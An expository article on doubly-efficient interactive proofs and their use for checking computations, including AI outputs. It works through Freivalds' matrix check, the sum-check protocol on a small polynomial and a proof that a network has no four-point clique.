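# Doubly-efficient interactive proofs and the checking of AI outputs

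## Interactive proofs and the algebra they use

A doubly-efficient interactive proof lets a weak computer check the result of a long computation done by a stronger, untrusted one. The weak computer, called the verifier, asks the strong one, called the prover, a series of questions, some of them chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects the result. If the result is right and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts. If the result is wrong, the verifier very probably rejects it, whatever the prover answers. The proof is called doubly efficient because the honest prover does only moderately more work than the computation itself took, and the verifier does far less. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced the notion in 2008. The usual motivating case is cloud computing, where a business sends its data to a provider, gets an answer back, and cannot easily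 tell whether the provider dropped some of the data, had a hardware fault or lied.

People who use large AI models are often in a similar position, since a model can produce a long calculation or a large program faster than anyone can go through it. The theory applies directly when the claim is about a computation that someone can write down exactly. The standard proofs fail when a task depends on human judgement or outside data, as much of what people ask of AI systems does.

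### Freivalds' check

The simplest example, checking a matrix product, needs no conversation. A matrix is a table of numbers, here with n rows and n columns. To get the entry in row i and column j of the product AB, one multiplies each number in row i of A by the matching number in column j of B and adds the results. This takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in all. Suppose someone claims that a matrix C equals AB. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check this without recomputing AB. The verifier picks a list r of n random numbers, computes Br, then A(Br), then Cr, and accepts if A(Br) equals Cr. If C equals AB, the verifier always accepts, because A(Br) = (AB)r.

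Multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers takes n² multiplications, and the check does this three times. For n = 4096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, or about 1,400 times fewer.

A small example shows how the check can catch an error or miss it. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover sends a C with 51 in place of 50. If the verifier draws r = (1, 1), then A(Br) = (41, 93) and Cr = (41, 94), so the verifier rejects. If it draws r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the verifier accepts, because the zero cancels the second column of C, which contains the error.

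A wrong C passes this check with probability at most 1/p if each entry of r is chosen at random from p values, where p is a prime and all arithmetic is modulo p (keeping only the remainder after division by p). If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in column j. If all entries of r except the j-th are fixed, that row times r equals a nonzero multiple of the j-th entry of r plus a constant, and exactly one of the p possible values of that entry makes the product zero. For a prime of 61 binary digits, the probability is less than one in a billion billion.

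All of this depends on the prover handing over C before the verifier draws r. A prover who knew in advance that r = (1, 0) could fill the second column of C with anything.

Multiplying two matrices can take fewer than n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81, and for half a century nobody could rule out that the exponent could be lowered to 2, in which case checking would save almost nothing on very large matrices. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, and it reports having formalised the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the result and also gives the manuscript's bound for fixed sizes: any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. (The Lean version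 covers the exponent, for methods that do not divide, but not this explicit bound.) The bound overtakes the number of multiplications in Freivalds' check at n = 1296, and at n = 4096 it is 67 million, compared with 50 million for the check.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed an explicit method with an exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gave another. These methods give upper bounds on the number of operations needed and leave open whether a faster method exists. If OpenAI's lower bound holds, no faster method exists, and checking a product takes fewer operations than computing it by even the best possible method, though the guaranteed advantage grows only as the fourth root of n. The advantage is much larger over methods that people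 actually run. Strassen's algorithm, applied recursively down to single entries, needs about 14 billion multiplications at n = 4096, or 275 times as many as the check.

### Prover, verifier and conversation

Freivalds' check already has a prover, who supplies C, and a verifier who tosses coins. Two groups added conversation in 1985, independently of each other: Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in one paper, and László Babai in another. An interactive proof concerns a set of true statements, each written as a string x. The verifier is a randomised procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of x. The two parties exchange messages and the verifier decides. Two conditions must hold:

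- **Completeness.** If x is true, the verifier accepts after talking with the honest prover. (Some definitions allow a small chance of failure here.)
- **Soundness.** If x is false, then for every strategy that a prover might follow, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, the soundness error.

Completeness only has to hold for one prescribed prover, but soundness must hold against every prover, including those with unlimited computing power, so that the verifier does not have to trust the prover. The soundness error s does not have to be small at first. If the verifier runs the protocol k times with fresh randomness and accepts only when every run succeeds, the error falls to s^k.

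*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) starts with ordinary written proofs, which makes it easier to see what conversation and coin tosses add. NP is the class of problems in which every true statement has a short certificate that anyone can check quickly. For example, if a network has a route that visits every point exactly once, the route itself is the certificate. Nobody knows a short certificate that works in general for showing that a network has no such route, and going through all the possible routes takes exponential time.

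By asking questions, a verifier can sometimes check a claim that a certificate could not prove. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff used the claim that a number a is not a square modulo n. For n = 7, the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4, and suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier secretly picks a number z from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin to decide whether to send z² or 3z² modulo 7. Since z² is always 1, 2 or 4 and 3z² is always 3, 5 or 6, the prover can tell how the coin fell. If the prover instead claims that 2 is not a square, the claim is false, because 3² = 9 leaves the remainder 2. The verifier then sends z² or 2z², and both are equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4. The message does not depend on the coin, so the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly in all of twenty rounds is about one in a million. The verifier could easily check the claim alone for n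 = 7, but nobody knows a fast way to do so when n is large and the verifier does not know its prime factors.

Without coin tosses, the conversation is useless too, because the prover could work out every question of a deterministic verifier in advance and write down the whole exchange as an ordinary certificate. The example with squares also needs the coin to stay hidden. In Babai's version, the verifier shows the prover all its coins as it tosses them. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that this does not limit what can be proved, since any proof with hidden coins can be converted into one with open coins by adding two rounds. But the conversion is a problem for doubly-efficient proofs because, as Goldreich (2018) points out in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, the resulting prover is no longer efficient.

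### IP = PSPACE, and the price the prover pays

IP is the class of all problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP as well as problems that seem far harder, such as deciding whether a logical formula with alternating "for all" and "there exists" is true. Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the technique that Adi Shamir used to show that IP and PSPACE are the same class. A verifier with limited computing power can therefore check the result of a computation that may take exponentially many steps.

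The theorem was of little practical use because the honest prover takes too long. The original definition puts no limit on the honest prover's work, and in the constructions the prover computes sums with one term for every setting of a list of bits at least as long as the computation's memory. The time this takes grows exponentially with the memory. A program that uses 1,000 bits of memory may finish in a millisecond, but its prover would need roughly 2^1000 steps. Goldreich says this running time limits the practical use of such proofs, though they may still be worthwhile for a prover who already holds something the verifier lacks, such as the certificate for an NP statement. Wang raises the same objection to the sum-check protocol, the core of the technique, because its honest prover needs more than polynomial time on general computations.

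Lund and colleagues turned statements of logic into statements about polynomials. Later efficient proofs use the same technique on computations.

### Circuits and finite fields

The translation starts from a circuit, a fixed diagram of a computation. In a Boolean circuit, every wire carries 0 or 1 and every gate computes AND, OR or NOT. In an arithmetic circuit, the wires carry numbers and the gates add or multiply. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. (Papers often write S for size as well as for memory, which is a different quantity.) The depth D is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps the computation would take if every gate ran as soon as its inputs were ready. Adding eight numbers takes seven gates. The depth is 7 if the numbers are added one after another, and 3 if they are added in pairs, then the sums are added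 in pairs, and so on. Schoolbook multiplication of two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 137 billion gates but has a depth of only 13, with one layer of multiplications followed by twelve of additions.

Three substitutions turn any Boolean circuit into an arithmetic one: NOT a becomes 1 − a, a AND b becomes ab, and a OR b becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The new expressions give the same results as the old ones when the inputs are 0 or 1, but they also accept other numbers. For example, with a = 3 and b = 5, the formula for OR gives −7. Such values have no logical meaning, but they give the verifier many more places to test a claim.

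The numbers in these circuits come from a finite field, a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The remainders modulo a prime p are one example. Modulo 11, 3 × 4 = 12 leaves remainder 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 4. Ordinary whole numbers would work poorly here because they grow longer with every multiplication and there is no way to pick one at random with all equally likely.

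### Two polynomials rarely agree

Nearly everything that follows relies on a fact from school algebra. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, agree on at most d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d and so has at most d roots. For example, x² + 1 and 3x − 1 agree only at x = 1 and x = 2. So if a verifier compares two different polynomials at a random point of a field with p elements, it fails to detect the difference with probability at most d/p.

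Two people can use this to check whether their copies of a long file are identical. Each treats the characters of the file as the coefficients of a polynomial. One picks a random point and sends it with the polynomial's value there, and the other compares that value with their own polynomial's value at the same point. For a file of a million characters and a 61-bit prime, two different files pass as equal less than once in a trillion attempts, and the check requires sending only two numbers.

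Freivalds' check also works if the verifier draws a single random number t and uses the list 1, t, t², …, tⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying a row of C by this list evaluates at t the polynomial whose coefficients are the row's entries. The error rises from 1/p to (n − 1)/p. For n = 4096 and the same prime, this is still below 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A nonzero polynomial in several variables can have many more zeros than its degree. The product xy has degree 2 but is zero whenever x or y is zero, which modulo 11 means 21 of the 121 points. But the Schwartz–Zippel lemma states that a nonzero polynomial of total degree d (the largest sum of exponents in any term) is zero at a random point with probability at most d/p, however many variables it has. For xy the bound is 2/11, or 22 of the 121 points. Freivalds' original check is the case d = 1, with the n entries of r as the variables.

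### The low-degree extension

Most data does not arrive as a polynomial. It arrives as a table, and the low-degree extension turns the table into a polynomial that agrees with it and is also defined between its entries. Take four values, indexed by two bits x and y:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | 2 | 5 |
| **x = 1** | 3 | 1 |

For each cell, write a product that equals 1 at that cell and 0 at the other three, multiply it by the value in the cell, and add everything up:

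f(x, y) = 2(1 − x)(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 3x(1 − y) + 1xy = 2 + x + 3y − 5xy

Setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives the values in the table. The polynomial is also defined at points outside the table, such as (2, 3), where it equals 2 + 2 + 9 − 30 = −17, which is 5 modulo 11. It is the only polynomial of degree at most 1 in each of x and y that fits the four values.

If the 1 in the corner changes to 2, the new extension is the old one plus xy. The tables differ in only one of their four cells, but the extensions differ wherever xy is not zero, which is at 100 of the 121 points. A verifier who checks one random cell would therefore miss the change three times in four. One who checks a random point of the extension would miss it about one time in six, and almost never if the prime is large.

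The same method extends a table of 2^m values to a polynomial in m variables with total degree at most m. A table of about a million entries needs twenty variables, so the extensions of two different tables agree on at most a fraction 20/p of all points. A one-variable polynomial could also fit the million values, but its degree could be as high as a million, which would make this bound on the error about fifty thousand times larger. A verifier who holds the table can evaluate the extension at any one point without computing the rest, in time roughly proportional to the table's length.

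## What the prover and the verifier may spend

The interactive proofs behind IP = PSPACE leave the honest prover with so much work that nobody could use them to delegate a computation. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum therefore added limits on running time to the usual two conditions. Suppose that an algorithm can decide in T steps whether a statement x of length n is true. A doubly-efficient interactive proof for such statements must still have completeness, and soundness against every prover, here with a soundness error of at most 1/2. Two conditions are new:

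- **Prover's time.** The honest prover takes at most p(T) steps, where p is a polynomial that does not depend on T.
- **Verifier's time.** The verifier takes a number of steps close to n or, in looser versions, far fewer than T.

If the verifier had no time limit, it could ignore the prover and run the T-step algorithm itself, which would satisfy all the other conditions but gain nothing. The time limit is not enough by itself, because a fast verifier could accept everything, which violates soundness, or reject everything, which violates completeness. Without the limit on the honest prover, the proofs behind IP = PSPACE would qualify as doubly efficient.

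*Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) gives the limit on the prover in the same form. The limit is still generous, since the definition allows a prover that takes 100T steps and also one that takes T² steps. If T is a billion, which a processor gets through in about a second, the first prover needs under two minutes and the second needs about thirty years.

The verifier generally has to read the statement, which already takes n steps, so an almost-linear verifier does little more than read it. Goldreich deliberately keeps the term "almost linear" vague. Under the strictest interpretation, the verifier takes at most n times a fixed power of log n steps. Under a looser one, there is a family of protocols, one for each ε > 0, in which the verifier takes on the order of n^(1+ε) steps. The first bound is smaller only for extremely long inputs. When n is a billion, for example,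 n^1.1 is about 8n, while n(log n)² is about 900n.

In recent papers on longer computations, the verifier only has to run in time polynomial in n. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) constructs such proofs for computations with polynomial memory and T up to n^O(log n). For n = 1024, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰, while n³, a possible running time for the verifier, is about a billion. Nobody could run a prover for 10³⁰ steps, so such cases are of theoretical interest. If T were only n³, a polynomial limit on the verifier would be useless, because the verifier could redo the whole computation within that limit.

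### Why cheating provers get no limit

The limit on the prover's time applies only to the honest strategy. Goldreich explains that limiting the honest prover makes the claim stronger, while limiting cheating provers makes it weaker. The first limit shows that a provider can convince the verifier within that time. The second leaves the verifier exposed to anyone who exceeds it, and the verifier rarely knows what hardware or algorithms a dishonest provider has. For example, a system that is sound only as long as nobody can factor large numbers fails once somebody can. This is a practical worry because Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects that some of the algorithms now coming out of AI companies will break cryptosystems in current use.

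Researchers call a system an argument, rather than a proof, when it is sound only against provers with bounded computing time. Readers cannot tell from the label "doubly-efficient" which guarantee a system offers, since Rothblum also applies it to arguments in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*.

Designers of ordinary interactive proofs can accept imperfect completeness, meaning that the verifier occasionally rejects a true statement, because a known conversion removes such errors afterwards. This conversion doesn't help with doubly-efficient proofs because, like the conversion to open coins, it makes the honest prover inefficient.

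### Rounds, messages and the circuit

Each round makes the verifier wait for a reply. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for circuits takes on the order of log n rounds per layer. If n is about a billion and the circuit has 1,000 layers, that comes to about 30,000 rounds, or 25 minutes of waiting if each reply takes a twentieth of a second. The verifier must also read every message, so its time limit caps the amount of communication.

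The verifier also needs a description of the computation it is checking. If the circuit has about T gates, reading them one by one would take about as long as running the computation. The verifier doesn't have to read all 137 billion gates of the circuit for schoolbook matrix multiplication, because a short rule gives the inputs of every gate. The general theorems cover circuits of this regular kind, called log-space uniform, meaning that a program with very little memory can work out the wiring.

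For an irregular circuit, the verifier or someone it trusts has to process the whole circuit once in advance, which saves work only if the circuit is used on multiple inputs. If this preprocessing takes as long as one run of the computation, and each check takes a thousandth of that, then by the second input preprocessing and checking together have taken less work than recomputing every output. After 1,000 inputs, they have taken a five-hundredth of the work of recomputing.

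### Certificates, written proofs and several provers

Some problems need no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. One example is finding a clique, a set of points in a network that are all directly connected to one another. Finding five people in a group of 1,000 who all know each other might require going through about 8 trillion sets of five, but checking a proposed set means looking up ten pairs. For a fixed clique size, the search takes polynomial time, so a prover who sends the clique satisfies all four conditions.

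Goldreich gives linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, as another case. Suppose the prover claims that the maximum of x + y is 3 when x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + y ≤ 7. The values x = 2 and y = 1 satisfy both constraints and add up to 3. To show that no allowed values give a larger sum, the prover sends the multipliers 2/5 and 1/5 for the first and second constraints respectively. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives x + y ≤ 3. Every linear program with an optimal solution has such multipliers, and the prover can find them in polynomial time.

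NP certificates do not in general satisfy the limit on the prover, because NP requires only that a certificate exists, not that anyone can find it quickly. Interaction is useful for claims such as "this network has no clique of five", for which nobody knows a certificate that a verifier can check in near-linear time.

A probabilistically checkable proof is a long written proof that a verifier can test by reading a few random positions. The test works only if the text is fixed before the verifier picks the positions, because a remote prover answering queries one at a time could make up each answer to suit the query. An interactive proof remains sound even though the prover can adapt its answers to the questions.

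In a multi-prover proof, the verifier questions two or more provers separately and compares their answers. All the provers may be dishonest, but they must not communicate during the questioning, which is hard to enforce when they are computers on a network.

Delegation to several servers assumes instead that at least one of them is honest. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum published a protocol of this type in 2011. If two servers report different results for a computation of a trillion steps, the verifier asks both for a short fingerprint of the machine's state halfway through. If the fingerprints match, the computations diverge in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The verifier repeats the check on that half, and after about forty rounds only a single disputed step remains, which the verifier carries out itself.

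An honest server does little extra work, but the verifier accepts a false result if all the servers agree on it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to a similar assumption in debate between AI models, which needs two of equal ability, one of them truthful. A doubly-efficient interactive proof needs no honest party besides the verifier.

### Claims with more than one right answer

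The definition concerns yes/no claims, but it also covers any computation with a single correct output, since "the output on x is y" is a yes/no claim. A search problem, however, may have many valid answers, and a dishonest prover can pick the one that suits it. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2020) gives the example of a central authority that chooses shared parameters for a cryptographic system. Many choices look equally good, but the authority might pick one for which it knows a secret that breaks the system.

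Their remedy, the doubly-efficient pseudo-deterministic proof, picks one canonical solution for each input, such as the first in some fixed order. With the honest prover, the verifier outputs the canonical solution. With any other prover, it outputs either that solution or a rejection. If there is no solution, it rejects. In each case, this holds with probability at least 2/3. The honest prover takes time polynomial in T, the number of rounds is constant, and the verifier's time approaches zero as a fraction of T as inputs grow.

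The 3-SUM problem, which asks for three numbers in a list that add up to zero, is an example. The list −5, 1, 4, 2, 3 has two solutions, −5 + 1 + 4 and −5 + 2 + 3. The canonical one is −5 + 1 + 4, because its numbers come earlier in the list. Anyone can check either sum, but the prover must also show that no solution comes before the one it sends.

To prove that no triple sums to zero, Goemans and colleagues use a certificate that Marco Carmosino and colleagues devised in 2016. The prover names a prime p of about n^1.5 and lists every triple whose sum is divisible by p. With a well-chosen p, the list contains only about n^1.5 of the roughly n³ triples. The verifier can count these triples without going through them, by multiplying polynomials of degree below p. If the count matches the list and no listed sum is zero, then no triple sums to zero, because zero is divisible by every prime and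 such a triple would be on the list. The verifier needs about n^1.5 steps and the prover about n².

How much the verifier gains depends on how fast anyone can solve the problem without help. Researchers had long believed that 3-SUM takes about n² steps and that finding a zero-weight triangle takes about n³. Such a triangle is three connected points, in a network of n points, with connection weights that add up to zero. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which Vassilevska Williams (2026) wrote with Josh Alman, presents faster algorithms that Anthropic found in 2026. The table compares solving with verifying, leaving out logarithmic factors. For cliques, the solver is Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak's 1985 method, which uses matrix multiplication, and the 2026 figures use the exponent 9/4.

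| Problem | Solver, 2020 | Solver, late 2026 | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SUM | n² | n^1.9992 or less | n^1.5 |
| Zero-weight triangle | n³ | slightly below n³ | n^2.75 |
| Clique of 6 | n^4.75 | n^4.5 | n^5 |
| Clique of 9 | n^7.12 | n^6.75 | n^6 |

The verifiers for 3-SUM and triangles keep most of their advantage, but that may not last. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that several improvements followed within days, and it extends the speed-up to sums of any odd number of terms above three. Bill Gasarch, in the blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), suggested retreating to the conjecture that no algorithm for 3-SUM beats n^1.5. An algorithm that reached n^1.5 would be as fast as the verifier, so checking a proof would save no time.

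For cliques of six, the verifier was slower than the solver even in 2020, so the proof is of no use. More rounds can make the verifier faster. Goldreich describes a proof with about log n rounds that a graph has no clique of a given size, in which the verifier's time is near-linear in the size of the graph.

When OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, it also removed a main reason for believing that large cliques are hard to find. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that what researchers had derived from the hypothesis may still be true.

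### Which problems can have such proofs

The limits on the prover and the verifier also restrict which problems can have doubly-efficient proofs. Goldreich shows this by simulating the conversation in two ways.

If a problem has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time prover and a near-linear-time verifier, it also has a randomised polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm runs both programs on one computer and checks whether the verifier accepts. The verifier always accepts a true statement and rejects a false one at least half the time, so a few repetitions make the error small.

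The limit on memory comes from the verifier alone. Let ℓ be its running time, which is close to n. In ℓ steps it can toss at most ℓ coins and handle at most ℓ bits of messages. A computer can check whether some prover strategy makes the verifier accept for every outcome of its coins by going through all possible conversations one at a time, keeping only the current one in memory. The honest strategy does this when the statement is true, and no strategy does when it is false, because each one then fails for at least half of the outcomes.

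The search works backwards from finished conversations, as in the analysis of a board game. A finished conversation is good if the verifier accepts for all coin outcomes consistent with it. An earlier position where the prover moves is good if at least one message leads to a good position, and one where the verifier moves is good if every possible message does. The computer has to store only the current conversation and about one bit for each turn, so near-linear memory is enough.

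Any problem with such a proof thus has a fast algorithm and one that needs little memory, but the two may be different. The search through conversations can take around 2^ℓ steps, and the honest prover may use far more memory than n. Goldreich left open whether every such problem has a single algorithm that is both fast and low in memory use. One reason to doubt this is that regular circuits of polynomial size and depth about n have doubly-efficient proofs, but nobody knew how to evaluate all of them in polynomial time with near-linear memory.

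The memory limit does not exclude any problem that a multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, can solve in about n² steps. This follows from Ryan Williams's 2025 proof that any T-step computation on such a machine can be done with about √(T log T) memory. When the verifier runs in time polynomial in n, the same search through conversations takes polynomial memory, so even proofs for very long computations cannot cover problems that need more than polynomial memory.

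## The sum-check protocol, worked on a small polynomial and on cliques

We can often turn a claim that something does not exist into a claim about a sum. For example, a network has no four-node cliques exactly when their count is zero, and we can compute that count from a sum with one term for each choice of four nodes. With 1,024 nodes, this sum has about a trillion terms. The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check it by exchanging a few short messages with the prover and then evaluating one polynomial at one point.

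Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) developed the technique in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* for one quantity, the permanent of a matrix. Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, soon adapted it to sums over all inputs made of 0s and 1s, the form most later proofs use.

### One variable at a time

Let g be a polynomial in m variables over a finite field. The prover claims that the values of g at the 2^m inputs made of 0s and 1s add up to H. Each round removes one variable from the sum:

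1. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X) in a single variable. An honest prover gets it by putting X in place of x₁ and adding up g over all 0/1 values of the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that the degree of s₁ is no higher than the degree of g in x₁, and that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = H. If either check fails, it rejects.
3. The verifier draws a random field element r₁, called the challenge, and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that g(r₁, x₂, …, xₘ), summed over all 0/1 values of the remaining variables, equals s₁(r₁).
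4. The two parties do the same with x₂, then x₃, and so on. After m rounds no sum is left, only a claim about the single value g(r₁, …, rₘ). The verifier computes this value itself and accepts if the claim is right.

Take g = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ over the remainders modulo 101. When x₁ = 0, the four values of g are 0, 0, 0 and 1. When x₁ = 1, they are 2, 3, 2 and 4. The total is H = 12. For the first message, the honest prover adds up g(X, 0, 0) = 2X³, g(X, 0, 1) = 2X³ + X, g(X, 1, 0) = 2X³ and g(X, 1, 1) = 2X³ + X + 1, which gives 8X³ + 2X + 1. If the verifier's challenges are 2, 3 and 6, the run goes as follows:

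| Round | Message | Values at 0 and 1 | Claimed sum | Challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 1 and 11 | 12 | 2 | 69 |
| 2 | X + 34 | 34 and 35 | 69 | 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 5X + 16 | 16 and 21 | 37 | 6 | 46 |

The verifier then computes g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 and accepts. For a sum of eight terms, the protocol takes more work than adding them up, but each further variable doubles the number of terms and adds only one round.

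### A prover who claims 13

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. The true first message would fail the check, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. So the prover sends 8X³ + 3X + 1, whose values are 1 and 12. This differs from the true polynomial by X, which is zero only at X = 0. If the verifier happens to draw 0, the new claim is true and the prover can answer honestly from then on. After any of the other 100 challenges, the prover has to defend another false claim:

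| Round | Message | Values at 0 and 1 | Claimed sum | Challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 1 and 12 | 13 | 2 | 71 |
| 2 | 3X + 34 | 34 and 37 | 71 | 3 | 43 |
| 3 | 11X + 16 | 16 and 27 | 43 | 6 | 82 |

The prover passes the check in every round, but g(2, 3, 6) is 46, not 82, so the verifier rejects. The verifier therefore needs the final evaluation. MIT's *SumCheck* lecture notes (2026) contain a similar example, in which the prover's original claim is true. The prover sends a wrong polynomial in the second round, passes that round's check, and fails at the end.

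A cleverer prover could have sent 45X³ + 71X² + 55X + 22. Its values at 0 and 1 are 22 and 92, which add up to 13 modulo 101, and it agrees with the true polynomial at 2, 3 and 4. With the challenge 2, this prover would have gone undetected. No false cubic can match the true polynomial at more than three points, since two different cubics agree on at most three.

The degree check prevents a much more effective way to cheat. Without it, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals 2 at X = 0 and agrees with the true message at the other 100 points. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 11, which add up to 13, and the prover would escape detection on 100 of the 101 possible challenges.

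### The soundness bound

The same reasoning works for any polynomial g with degree at most d in each of its m variables, over a field with p elements. Suppose the claim at the start of some round is false. If the prover sends the true polynomial, the verifier rejects, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to the true sum, not the claimed one. To avoid rejection, the prover must send a different polynomial of degree at most d. The two polynomials agree on at most d field elements, so the challenge is one of these with probability at most d/p. After any other challenge, the next claim is also false.

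The probability that a false claim turns into a true one in any of the m rounds is therefore at most md/p. If this never happens, the last claim gives a wrong value for g at a single point, and the verifier notices when it computes that value. The same bound therefore applies to the soundness error. In the example, where the degrees in the three variables are 3, 1 and 1, the error is at most (3 + 1 + 1)/101, or about 5%. The argument only counts the points where two polynomials agree, so more computing power does not help a cheating prover. But the prover must send each polynomial before it learns the challenge, or it could always choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at that point.

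The verifier reads at most d + 1 numbers in each round and evaluates g once, at the end. It doesn't need to know g before then, because its challenges are random numbers. In proofs for circuits, the prover does much of this evaluation and gives the result as a new claim.

The honest prover does more work than the verifier. For its i-th message, it needs the values of a polynomial at d + 1 points, and each value is a sum of 2^(m−i) values of g. Over all the rounds, it evaluates g fewer than (d + 1)2^m times. In the proofs behind IP = PSPACE, m is so large that the prover takes exponential time. *Simple Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems for Locally-Characterizable Sets* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2018) applies the protocol to sums with only polynomially many terms. Such sums need only about log n variables, so the prover runs in polynomial time.

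### No clique of four among 1,024 points

Their simplest example is the claim that a network of n points has no clique of t points, for a fixed t. Take n = 1024 and t = 4. Let A(u, v) be 1 if the points u and v are directly connected and 0 otherwise, with A(u, u) = 0. For four points u, v, w and y, the product

A(u, v) · A(u, w) · A(u, y) · A(v, w) · A(v, y) · A(w, y)

is 1 if they form a clique and 0 if they do not. Adding up this product over all 1024⁴ = 2⁴⁰ ordered choices counts every clique 24 times, once for each order of its points. The total is zero exactly when there is no clique.

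The sum-check protocol needs a polynomial whose variables take the values 0 and 1, so the parties number the points from 0 to 1023 and write each number with ten binary digits. A is then a table of 2²⁰ entries indexed by twenty bits, and the parties replace it in each factor with its low-degree extension. The product of the six extensions is a polynomial P in 40 variables, so the protocol takes 40 rounds. Each variable occurs in three of the six factors, with degree 1 in each. P therefore has degree at most 3 in every variable, and each message consists of four numbers. The prover sends 160 numbers in all, or about 1.2 kilobytes with a 61-bit field.

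The field must have more elements than the largest possible total, which is at most n^t = 2⁴⁰. In a smaller field, the total could be zero even though the network has cliques. For example, a network with exactly 101 cliques of four gives a total of 24 × 101 = 2,424, which is zero modulo 101. The prover could then claim a sum of zero and answer every question honestly, and the verifier would accept. A 61-bit prime p is large enough to prevent this. With such a prime, the soundness error md/p is at most 40 × 3 divided by roughly 2⁶¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

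At the end, the verifier has to evaluate P at a random point, which consists of four lists of ten field elements, one each for u, v, w and y. For each list (r₁, …, r₁₀), the verifier gives every point of the network a weight, which is a product of ten factors. The i-th factor is rᵢ if the i-th binary digit of the network point is 1, and 1 − rᵢ if it is 0. To evaluate the extension of A at two lists, the verifier multiplies, for every connected pair of points, the first point's weight from the first list by the second point's weight from the second list, and then adds up the products.

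The verifier computes six such sums and multiplies them. Each sum takes at most 2²⁰ multiplications, so the total is about 6 million. A direct search would check each set of four points once. There are about 46 billion such sets, 7,000 times the verifier's number of multiplications. The verifier's work is nearly proportional to the number of connections in the network, so it does even less when there are few.

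Computing the prover's messages in the obvious way would take about 2⁶⁰ steps, since the sum has 2⁴⁰ terms and evaluating the extension can mean going through all 2²⁰ entries of A. Goldreich and Rothblum avoid most of this work. In round i, at most i variables have values other than 0 and 1. The remaining variables determine which part of the table is needed, so the prover adds up at most 2^i entries to evaluate an extension. The number of terms in the sum halves with each round while the work per term at most doubles, so no round takes much more than 2⁴⁰ steps. At a billion steps a second, 2⁴⁰ steps take 18 minutes and 2⁶⁰ take 36 years. In general, the prover's time is n^t, up to logarithmic factors.

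The protocol can also prove how many cliques a network has. The prover claims that the sum is 24 times that number, rather than zero, and the rest of the protocol stays the same.

### Counting smaller and smaller cliques

A prover that takes n^t steps is no faster than one that tries every choice of t points, but there are faster ways to count cliques. In *Counting t-cliques*, Goldreich and Rothblum (2018) constructed another proof in which the prover can use these faster methods. It does not use the sum-check protocol and takes t − 2 rounds, or two for cliques of four.

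Each round uses the fact that a clique of four containing a point i consists of i and a triangle among i's neighbours. If the prover counts the triangles among each point's neighbours and adds up the counts, it gets four times the number of cliques of four. This replaces one claim about cliques of four with 1,024 claims about triangles, one for each point.

To combine these claims into one, the parties give each point a weight and define the weight of a triangle as the product of its three points' weights. If the neighbours of i have weight 1 and all other points have weight 0, the total weight of all triangles is the number of triangles among i's neighbours. For each point j, the parties then use as its weight the polynomial in z of degree at most 1,023 that, for every i, equals 1 at z = i if j is a neighbour of i and 0 otherwise. The total weight of all triangles is then a polynomial in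 z of degree at most 3 × 1,023 = 3,069.

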